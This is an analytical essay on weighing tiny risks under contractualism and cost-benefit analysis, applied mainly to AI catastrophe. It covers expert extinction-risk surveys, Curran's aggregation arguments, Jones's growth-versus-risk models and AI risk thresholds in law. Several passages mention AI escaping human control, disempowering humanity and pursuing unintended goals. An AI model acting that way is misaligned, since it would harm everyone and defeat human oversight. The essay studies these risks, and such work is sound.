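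These sums treat the answers of different people as if they came from one person, and the arsenic study is too small to prove anything so precise. The fixed part may also reflect inattention to the numbers rather than what people would pay to avoid fear. But Sunstein describes an experiment on risky investments in which probability affected the prices people would pay, though it had little effect on how worried they felt. He counts worry as a loss even when it doesn't change what anyone does.

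If so, a resident's complaint against the plant has two parts:

complaint = *p* × *L* + *F*.

The resident is afraid now, whether or not the fumes ever kill her, so there is no reason to discount her fear by the chance that she will die. Suppose her fear counts as a loss of 5 a year, on the scale where her risk counts as 1 and the cheap power as 3. Her gain of 2 from the plant becomes a loss of 3, so she now has a complaint against running it. At the American price of $14.20 per micromort, the fear of ten million such residents would amount to a loss of $710 million a year, five times the value of the expected deaths.

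The resident's fear counts under either rule. Under the threshold rule, her one-micromort risk counts for nothing but her fear still counts as 5, so an official who drops a risk because it is below the threshold may be leaving out the larger part of the complaint. Under the full-weight rule, the complaint about death is so large that the fear adds little to it.

Counting fear has some unwelcome results. Cutting the resident's risk by four fifths removes only 0.8 from her complaint if she remains just as afraid. A useless box with a green light would remove 2.5 if it halved her fear, so planners who looked only at the totals would prefer the box. They could also prevent the fear by keeping the plant's emissions secret. And a campaigner who frightened the town with false claims would strengthen the case against the plant.

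Contractualists can reply that residents could reasonably reject a principle that lets officials deceive them about their own safety, even if the deception calmed them. They could also count only the fear that a typical resident would feel after hearing an honest account of the risk. That would remove much of the campaigner's influence, but not the fear of people who know the odds and are still afraid.

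Sunstein cites studies in which people became more concerned after discussing a small risk, even when most of what they heard was reassuring. In experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues, people reported feeling much more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon when the two risks were equal. The difference was about as large as the effect of making a risk 4,000 times as great. Comparing the risk with normal levels roughly halved that figure, and the researchers thought such comparisons worked best coming from a trusted, neutral source. If no honest way of reducing the fear works, Sunstein thinks spending money on extra protection can be justified when the relief is worth the cost.

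### Where people place AI

AI was not among the 30 items in the 1978 survey, but it has many of the features the researchers associated with dread and the unknown. It is new, people outside the companies that build it have little control over it, and some of the harms they worry about could affect everyone at once.

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, published as *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 57 percent rated the risks of AI to society as high and 25 percent rated its benefits as high. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which draws on a survey of experts and leaders, ranked the adverse outcomes of AI 30th among global risks over the next two years but fifth over the next ten. Both surveys cover many possible harms, including lost jobs and false information, so neither measures how likely people think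 an AI catastrophe is.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing for probability neglect in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable 71 things were that AI might do or cause. Perceived risks and benefits together predicted almost all the variation in desirability, while perceived likelihood had no significant effect. This resembles the shock experiment, but it isn't clearly a mistake, because people can reasonably judge how good or bad an outcome would be without considering whether it will happen. It would be a mistake only if they used the same desirability rating to decide how much to give up to prevent the outcome.

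People's dread of AI is poor evidence of how large the danger is. Dread can lead someone to give a tiny chance far too much weight, but a dreaded danger isn't necessarily unlikely. People who find the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd may be making the opposite mistake, like those who would skip their seat belts because the risk of a single trip looked like zero.

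## What each rule says about an AI catastrophe

Planners can't use fear to judge how likely an AI catastrophe is, so they have to rely on estimates from people who study AI. These estimates are degrees of belief, and they differ enormously.

### What experts estimate

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In September 2026 it published its latest results, from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis included 1,580 answers. The median researcher put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023.

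The outcome is broader than death. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 question, which covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expects AI to take power from people without killing them could answer 50 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts more directly about deaths. In its May and June 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

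| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |

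An average person's risk is the panel's figure multiplied by the share of people who would die. The lowest figure, 0.08 percent by 2030, gives at least 80 micromorts, or roughly 20 a year, which is twice our threshold of 10. The highest figure gives at least 10,000 micromorts by 2100, or more than 130 a year, which exceeds the average American's risk on the roads.

Individual experts disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates ranging from below 0.01 percent, by the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. Spread evenly over the decade, that is more than 10,000 micromorts a year, higher than the average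 American's risk of dying from all causes. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

These numbers may be unreliable. Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't reply, and those who did may be either more worried or less worried than the rest. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how an earlier round framed its question. The interviews with laboratory staff in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* include one estimate of about 50 percent and another of at least 10 percent, but the interviewers admit that their sample isn't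 representative.

One way to check an estimate is to break it into parts. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might escape destruction by AI. Scientists may never manage to build extremely powerful systems, or governments may ban them. If such systems do appear, their goals may keep them from destroying us, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Destruction requires all four to fail. If each has an even chance of failing once the others have failed, the total risk is 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. To bring it down to one in a million, each chance of failure would have to be about 3 percent. Someone could hold that view, but it takes a good deal of confidence in all four. (The three philosophers count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as destruction too, and look thousands of years ahead.)

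A person who calls the risk tiny disagrees with most of the published estimates. She may be right, but she needs an argument about AI, because a rule for ignoring small chances doesn't show that this chance is small.

### From one in a billion to one in ten

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion or so people alive, so that each person's risk equals the chance of the catastrophe. We could remove the whole risk either by spending money that would otherwise save one patient from certain death, or by imposing on everyone the small harm from option B of our first comparison, one ten-millionth of a death. The threshold is 1 in 100,000 over the period the risk covers.

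The table shows which of these sacrifices each rule would accept.

| Each person's risk | Expected deaths | Proportional discounting | Threshold rule | Full-weight rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | About 8 | Neither | Neither | Small cost; ties with the patient |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,300 | Small cost only | Neither | Small cost; ties with the patient |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 million | Small cost only | Small cost only | Small cost; ties with the patient |
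| 1 in 10 | 830 million | Small cost only | Small cost only | Small cost; ties with the patient |

Under proportional discounting, we should save the patient in every row, because her complaint is 1 and nobody else's exceeds 0.1, even when we expect 830 million deaths. A utilitarian would let her die in every row, since even the first has eight expected deaths. But the utilitarian and the proportional discounter agree about the small cost in every row, because everyone has the same prospect.

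The threshold rule differs from proportional discounting only when the risk is one in a million, where it gives no weight to 8,300 expected deaths that we could prevent very cheaply. Most of the expert estimates imply a larger risk, so for AI the choice between these two rules matters less than the ban on adding complaints together.

Under the full-weight rule, everyone has a complaint of 1, the same as the patient's. If we then save the greater number, as most people would in the lifeguard case, the patient dies in every row. But she would also have to die if only two people each faced a one-in-a-billion chance of death.

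### Why a shared fate weakens complaints

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, the philosopher Emma Curran argues that contractualists have little reason to work against catastrophes of this kind, whether they judge by prospects or by outcomes. She grants future people the same sort of complaints as people alive today, and doesn't assume that they matter less.

Her argument starts with a case called Chancy Treatment. A hundred million people each have a 0.005 percent risk of a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove that risk. We can expect the pills to save 5,000 lives. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. We can afford the pills or Arthur's treatment, but not both.

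If we judge complaints ex ante, the strength of Arthur's is almost 1 and that of each other person's is 0.00005. His is about 20,000 times as strong, so we must treat him.

If the risks are independent, it is practically certain that about 5,000 people will die without the pills. Judged ex post, each of them will have a complaint as serious as Arthur's, so contractualists who settle such ties by counting people seem able to choose the pills.

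Curran then changes one detail to give the dependent version, in which either all hundred million people get the disease or none of them does. The expected number of deaths is still 5,000, but 5,000 deaths is not a possible outcome, and the pills have a 99.995 percent chance of saving nobody. Ex post, a hundred million people have a complaint of death, but we have to discount each one by 99.995 percent, which again leaves 0.00005, so both the ex ante and ex post views favor Arthur.

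AI catastrophe, asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes resemble the dependent version. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) applies the same argument to a donor who can either save ten dying patients or pay for AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of AI killing all hundred million people in a country. The research prevents 50 expected deaths, against ten for the treatment, but each citizen's complaint is only 0.0000005, the reduction in their own risk of death.

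In the discussion of a forum *Summary* of Curran's working paper, the philosopher Richard Chappell asked why an outcome that will probably never happen gives anybody an ex post complaint. The reply was that a theory has to guide decisions before anyone knows the outcome. It also has to discount unlikely harms, because otherwise it would forbid curing someone's terrible migraine if doing so created a 1 in 100 billion chance of killing a bystander.

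A drawback of the ex post view is that it stops favoring the citizens once they are certain to share the same fate, even though each citizen faces the same chance of the same loss in both versions of Chancy Treatment. Curran accepts this difference because she thinks expected deaths matter only as a guide to what we can really expect to happen. In the dependent version, the donor can't tell Arthur that others would have died in his place.

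### Adding up the discounted complaints

Limited aggregation doesn't help on Curran's test of relevance. It lets us add complaints only if they are serious enough to be relevant to the one they compete with, and Curran tests this by asking what a person may refuse to do for someone else. In one example, Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. If he crosses to help her, he runs a tiny risk that a car will kill him. He must cross anyway, so his complaint about that risk isn't relevant to her complaint about dying. Even a hundred million complaints like Harry's therefore can't compete with hers.

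This seems right for half a micromort. But if crossing carried a 1 in 10 chance of death, most people would think Harry could refuse. So by Curran's test, a complaint about a 1 in 10 risk may be relevant, and 8.3 billion such complaints could together outweigh the patient's. If the higher estimates are correct, a limited aggregationist could support a measure that removed the *whole* risk of an AI catastrophe, even if some patients would die as a result.

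Another suggestion, which Curran credits to Kacper Kowalczyk, is to judge relevance before discounting. Deaths are relevant to other deaths, so we could add up all the possible deaths first and multiply by their probability afterwards. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would save a great many passengers time but create a minute risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of an island. If we judge relevance first, the delays don't count against her death, so we could never open the flight path, however small the risk.

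### The volcano

Curran raises an uncomfortable consequence of her own argument. In her example Natural Disaster, a volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. An expensive engineering project would protect them, but the same money could save Donald, who is dying in another city. The project prevents 5,000 expected deaths. Each resident's complaint is only 0.0005, however, so contractualists must save Donald. It seems they could never justify ordinary protection against disasters, which Curran calls a hard bullet to bite.

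Her reply is that governments don't choose one project at a time. They run *programs* of protection, and a program may be almost certain to save lives when each project in it probably won't. Suppose 100 such cities each faced the same independent risk every year for a century. The chance of at least one eruption is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^10,000 ≈ 99.3 percent.

Even if the program led to the deaths of 10,000 patients like Donald, it would almost certainly save at least one city of 10 million. The complaints on the two sides are now nearly equal in strength, and the city has far more people.

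She admits two problems with this. A program with a 70 percent chance of saving lives seems worth having, but Donald's complaint still outweighs one discounted by 30 percent unless we allow some aggregation. A useless project could also be justified as part of a good program, since the program as a whole would still be justified with it included. We also have to decide which projects belong to one program, much as we had to decide which chimneys belonged to one plant.

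Curran also replies that measures can be unlikely to save anyone for different reasons. Earthquake-resistant buildings work, and if they save no one this year, it is because there was no earthquake. Over a long enough period there will be one. Efforts to protect the far future will probably save nobody because we can't predict what our actions will do, and waiting longer doesn't change that. She thinks a program against long-run catastrophes would need an impractical number of projects before it became nearly certain to save anyone.

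AI safety faces a more basic limit, because all its projects address the same risk, whereas each city has its own volcano. Together, the projects can't remove more than the whole of that risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, even a perfect program has a 90 percent chance of saving nobody, and each person's complaint in its favor never rises above 0.1. That complaint would approach 1 only if Yampolskiy's estimate were about right. Ex post contractualists who follow Curran therefore can't justify AI safety work by treating it as a single program unless they think catastrophe is likely or allow some aggregation.

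### Bed nets or AI safety

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* reaches a similar conclusion using prospects alone. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) pays for bed nets that protect people from malaria. The post, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, has three steps:

1. Contractualists should prevent a few certain and grave harms before any number of comparatively tiny ones, as in Transmitter Room.
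2. They should treat probabilities of death the same way. If Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying and 200 others have a 1 percent chance each, and we can remove only her risk or all of theirs, we should help Amy, although that leaves two expected deaths instead of half of one.
3. A donation for bed nets reduces some people's risk of death by much more than a donation against extinction reduces anyone's.

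Future people add little on this view, because any *particular* future person will almost certainly never exist. A different sperm or egg would have produced somebody else. But that argument depends on assigning complaints to particular people. Contractualists who instead assign complaints to a typical person in a position, such as "someone alive in 2100", don't have to discount for the odds of her conception.

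The post concedes that the third step could fail for AI. If the chance of extinction is high enough and a donor can change it enough, even a contractualist should prefer work on AI to bed nets. The post calls it doubtful that most people hold such views. It notes that people commonly assume an effort against extinction might cut the risk by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000. That would lower each living person's risk of death by 100 micromorts if the cut is absolute, but by only 10 if it is a ten-thousandth of a 10 percent risk.

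Several readers replied that the argument doesn't favor bed nets either. Suppose a net lowers a child's chance of dying by 0.3 percentage points, or 3,000 micromorts, which is probably generous. That is well above what the AI donation offers, but the child's complaint is still tiny next to that of a patient who will certainly die without an expensive operation. A strict ex ante contractualist should pay for the operation, even if spending the same money on nets would almost certainly save hundreds of children. Fischer answered that we can consider only the options donors take seriously and ask which of those contractualism favors. This keeps the comparison between nets and AI, but only by leaving out the option the theory ranks highest.

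Another reply was that the view discourages people from looking for better causes. Suppose we are sure to help A, and further research would instead give each of A, B and C a one-in-three chance of being helped. A would lose 67 percentage points and the others would gain only 33 each, so A's complaint rules out the research. Yet the view allows the same change if we consider B first and then C. Adding B takes 50 points from A and gives B 50, which is a tie. Adding C then takes 17 points each from A and B and gives C 33.

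Fischer's broader defense was that every moral theory has some terrible implications, and that he wanted to show what follows *if* contractualism is true. Someone who gives the theory a little credence then has a reason not to put all her money into preventing extinction, which is a much weaker conclusion than saying AI safety doesn't matter.

### The whole risk and one decision's share of it

The risk of an AI catastrophe could be 10 percent even if a single donation lowers a person's risk of death by only half a micromort. A complaint depends on the difference between two options, so the reduction is the figure to compare. Curran makes this point against critics who say that her AI example starts from too small a risk. A higher starting risk doesn't strengthen anyone's complaint if the donor can hardly change it.

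But some decisions change it much more than others. Suppose again that there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The effects in the table are invented for illustration.

| Decision | Cut in each person's risk | Strength of each complaint | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worldwide agreement that halves the risk | 5 percentage points | 0.05 | 415 million |
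| A national law | 1 percentage point | 0.01 | 83 million |
| A large research project | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 830,000 |
| A donation like the one in Curran's example | 5 in 10 million | 0.0000005 | 4,150 |

Under pairwise comparison, none of these complaints outweighs one dying patient's. All four justify the small burden option B places on everyone, even the donation, whose benefit to each person is five times the burden on her. Under the threshold rule, the donation counts for nothing if we ignore small *changes*, but it counts if we ignore only improbable *outcomes*, because the probability of the catastrophe is far above the threshold. The full-weight rule treats all four decisions the same, since it ignores how much of the risk each one removes.

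Curran limits her article to arguments from beneficence, which concern whom we should help. A company that creates part of the risk is in a different position. If a new AI system adds one basis point to everyone's chance of death, it imposes 100 micromorts on each person, about as much as a year on American roads. At the American price of $14.20 per micromort, that is a loss of $1,420 per person. Each person's complaint is still weak beside a dying patient's, but the company can wait without letting a patient die. That complaint has to be weighed against what users and investors would lose through the delay. If most users would lose less than $1,420, they have reason to object to the release for their own sake, and no one has to add up their complaints.

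Proportional discounting can still give the wrong answer here. An investor who would lose $1 million has a stronger complaint than anyone who bears the risk, just as the plant's shareholders did. If a hundred companies each add a basis point to everyone's risk, the total rises by about a percentage point, so judging each company separately brings back the accumulation problem.

### People who might die without AI

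*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A pause would reduce one risk of death but might increase others. If AI speeds up medical research, some people will die during the pause from diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

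Under the full-weight rule, any such person has a complaint of 1 against the pause, however slim her chance of a cure, and everyone has a complaint of 1 against carrying on. If a complaint that strong makes an option wrong, both options are wrong, and so is any compromise that leaves somebody with some chance of dying from the catastrophe or from lack of a cure.

Counting people doesn't break the tie either. There is a minute chance that advanced AI would save all 8.3 billion of us from an asteroid or a plague. Because the rule ignores probability, the possible deaths from those disasters count as much against a pause as the deaths from an AI catastrophe count in its favor. This holds whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in ten or one in a trillion.

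Proportional discounting avoids this deadlock because it compares the chances, but it may let one patient decide for everyone. Suppose she will soon die unless AI brings a cure in time, and continued development gives her a 20 percent chance of one. Suppose also that there is an independent 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone first. Her chance of survival is then 18 percent if development continues and zero if it pauses, so her complaint against the pause is 0.18. A healthy person's complaint against continuing is at most 0.1, even if a pause would remove the danger entirely. When the complaints are compared one against one, the patient's is larger, so development continues despite hundreds of millions of expected deaths.

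## Proposed limits on the risk of AI catastrophe

A fixed limit on each person's risk would stop development in such a case, however much the patient stood to gain. Planners could copy the limit from another industry, calculate it from the number of deaths they would accept, or set it by comparing AI's benefits with its dangers. The resulting limits differ by a factor of more than ten trillion.

### Copying a limit or capping the deaths

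In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) studied how other industries set risk limits, to inform limits for the most capable AI systems. They found that most regulators seem to have copied one another, and that many limit an individual's chance of death to 1 in 1,000,000 per year. Applied to an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, this limit allows a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of catastrophe per year, or about 8,300 expected deaths per year. If the catastrophe would kill one person in ten, the limit would allow a 1 in 100,000 chance per year, with the same number of expected deaths.

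A contractualist who discounts complaints by their probability can defend this limit, because nobody would have a stronger complaint about her risk than a resident near our plant. A utilitarian would object that the limit allows an expected 8,300 deaths a year, compared with ten from the plant.

If we instead capped expected deaths at ten a year, the permitted chance would be 10 ÷ 8.3 billion, or about 1.2 in a billion, which is 830 times as strict as the copied limit. But ten deaths a year would be an extraordinary safety record for a worldwide industry. If we capped expected deaths at the 36,640 that American roads caused in 2025, the permitted chance would be 4.4 in a million, which is looser than that limit. We can't use this arithmetic to choose the number of deaths to start from.

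A limit also has to specify what it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers of a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. If a limit applied to each AI model separately, everyone's total risk could grow with every release. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if each company compares its model with a baseline in which competitors release theirs anyway, every company can act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

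### The burning atmosphere and the collider

Physicists faced a similar question before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, because some had wondered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, discussed the danger with the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. According to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million. With about 2.3 billion people alive then, a three in a million chance means about 7,000 expected deaths, and a one in three million chance means about 800.

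Neither figure is reliable as an estimate of the risk. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Bethe had already rejected it in print, writing that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Kent also found no probability in the physicists' original analysis. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that he did say something like what it reported. If so, the figure is evidence of what one scientist thought acceptable during a world war, not of what anyone should accept from a commercial technology.

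Kent was writing about a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. A few people had worried that it might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists argued on theoretical grounds that this was very unlikely. They also used the survival of the Moon and the rate at which stars explode to calculate upper bounds on the risk. One group's main bound was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and the group concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But 50 million ten-year runs at that level of risk would have a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

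Kent restated the bounds as expected deaths. The first group's main bound allowed up to 120, and the second group's most cautious one allowed up to 60,000. The evidence ruled out anything higher, but the true risk might have been zero. Still, the second group had originally described even weaker bounds as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew such comments after Kent criticized them.

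His own limit is far stricter. He argues that, to be consistent with radiation policy, the annual chance of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 1 in 10^15, even if future generations are given no moral weight.

| How the limit is set | Highest yearly chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cap deaths at the US road total | 1 in 230,000 | 36,640 |
| Copy the usual individual limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,300 |
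| Cap deaths at ten | 1 in 830 million | 10 |
| Extend the British line for large accidents to the whole world | 1 in 830 billion | 0.01 |
| Kent's limit for physics experiments | 1 in 10^15 | 0.000008 |

Kent's limit may suit an experiment whose main benefit is knowledge, but it is harder to defend for a technology that might cure diseases or make everyone much richer. None of the limits in the table accounts for such benefits.

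### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, includes them. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. A year of life is worth *v* times what a person consumes in a year. For an average American, *v* is about 6, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and she consumes about $40,000. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

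*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*.

If AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent a year. This is nearly 17,000 times the limit we copied from other industries. Jones tries risks of 1 percent and 2 percent, which he says are "completely made up". Under the 1.7 percent limit, we should go ahead at 1 percent but stop at once at 2 percent.

As people get richer, *v* rises, so the acceptable risk falls. How quickly it falls depends on *γ*, which measures how fast extra money loses its value. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if *γ* is 1 and a quarter as much if *γ* is 2. With a yearly risk of 1 percent and *γ* at 1, Jones finds that we should use AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* at 2, we should stop after four and a half years,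 when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent.

The number of people cancels out of Jones's formula, because everyone gains from the growth and everyone loses if the world ends. If people were all alike, a contractualist who discounts complaints could therefore accept his limit without adding up different people's complaints. But Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to take the gamble than rich people. With *γ* at 2, the highest acceptable risk under his formula is 4 percent a year for someone who consumes half the average and 0.8 percent for someone who consumes twice the average.

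At the average limit of 1.7 percent, the poorer person's complaint against stopping is twice as strong, on Jones's measure of well-being, as the richer person's complaint against continuing. Their complaints become equal at a risk of about 2.2 percent, so pairwise comparison would allow slightly more risk than Jones's average does. This assumes that AI would raise both people's consumption by the same percentage. If most of the gains went to the rich, the poorer person would have much less reason to accept the risk.

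Jones's second model involves a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, there is a one-time risk at the start that everybody dies. If people survive, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and AI may also halve the ordinary death rate. The table shows the largest one-time risk worth taking.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
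|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can improve a year of life only up to a limit. Longer lives have a much larger effect on the acceptable risk. Jones explains that they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change a person's chance of being alive. If AI halves the death rate and he gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. Without the lower death rate, giving the future more weight reduces the acceptable risk.

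These results shouldn't be used as safety limits. The model compares taking the gamble now with never taking it, and Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. Suppose a company could cut a 4 percent risk to 1 percent by spending another year on safety. Releasing the system immediately would pass the 4.9 percent cutoff but would be a bad decision. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and notes that many people would disagree.

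### Paying to make AI safer

Cost–benefit analysis can also help us decide how far to reduce the risk, whatever its starting level. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI will go ahead and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in about a decade. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year of economic output per person.

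The right amount to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year of national output would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of its output every year for ten years, which would still leave a risk of 0.67 percent. He counts only the interests of people alive today.

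Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. In the baseline case, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the starting risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, that dollar would buy only about 30 cents' worth and would not be worth spending. The smaller risk still has its full proportional weight, with no threshold below which it is ignored, but spending money on it achieves too little. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones's summary that the right number is unknown but "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

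Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar argument about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They consider a package of precautions that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

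1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, or 550 micromorts.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that prevents about 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes after ten years and loses 7 percent of its value for each year of delay, it is worth $646 billion today.

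The package therefore passes. If everyone shares the cost equally, it passes even under the ban on adding up people's complaints, because each American would pay about $1,200 for safety worth about $1,960 to her.

The weak point is the claim about how much the package would achieve. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and saying the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, but this restates the claim more vividly without adding evidence. The result also has little bearing on AI in particular, because at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list is for AI safety and governance. On their other assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

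Shulman and Thornley reject a policy based on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They argue that it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in extinction risk, and that voters would not support it.

### What laws and companies use instead

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of limit for AI. A *compute threshold* is based on how much calculation went into training a model, a *capability threshold* on what the model can do, and a *risk threshold* on how likely it is to cause a given amount of harm. The amount of calculation is the easiest of these to measure but the poorest indicator of danger. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies choose a risk threshold first and use it to decide which capabilities call for extra precautions, but they don't propose a number for that threshold.

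For example, using invented figures, suppose a model can help someone make a dangerous virus. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that a capable group tries, the attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and a successful attack would kill one person in ten. Each person's risk is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 100 micromorts a year. To meet a limit of one micromort, the company would need safeguards that cut this risk by 99 percent. It could then adopt a simple rule that no model with this ability may go on sale without such safeguards, and its staff would only have to test for the ability.

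According to *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025), a blog post that repeats a press report, the physicist Max Tegmark and three students want companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. They call this probability the "Compton constant", an unfortunate name because Bethe had a low opinion of Compton's figure. Tegmark's own calculation reportedly gave 90 percent. The proposal, as reported there, doesn't say how high a probability would be too high.

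The main laws quantify the harm they cover but describe its probability only in words. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must set and publish their own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have gone further by forbidding the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of comparable harm. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law.

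The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes nearest to requiring a limit, though it doesn't specify what the limit should be. Companies that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to explain in advance how they will decide. They must define risk tiers by the model's capabilities, and may add probability estimates.

Developers' own frameworks mostly use capability levels too, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical". When they describe the remaining risk, they often use words rather than numbers. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) as "low".

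People can't tell from a word like "low" whether they have a complaint. Someone could reasonably call a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe low, because it probably won't happen. But if the catastrophe would kill everyone, that chance amounts to 1,000 micromorts per person and 8.3 million expected deaths. Someone else might use the same word for a chance of one in a billion. When nobody can turn a judgment into a number, a rating may still be the most honest way to report it, and is better than a false number.

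### A limit on something nobody can measure

The strongest reason to doubt numerical limits for AI is that the evidence can't show whether anyone meets them. By the method Mantel and Bryan used for mice, a company would need about 4.6 million independent trials without a disaster to show with 99 percent confidence that the risk per trial was below 1 in 1,000,000. Nobody can run such trials for a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

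The company would have to rely on an argument that the system is safe, which could be wrong. Suppose the argument concludes that the risk is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake and the true risk is 1 percent. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, ten times the copied limit, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Physicists faced the same difficulty with the collider. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described ways in which strangelets could be produced that the physicists' bounds did not rule out. But those physicists could also rely on well-tested theories of matter, while AI developers have no comparable theories of their systems.

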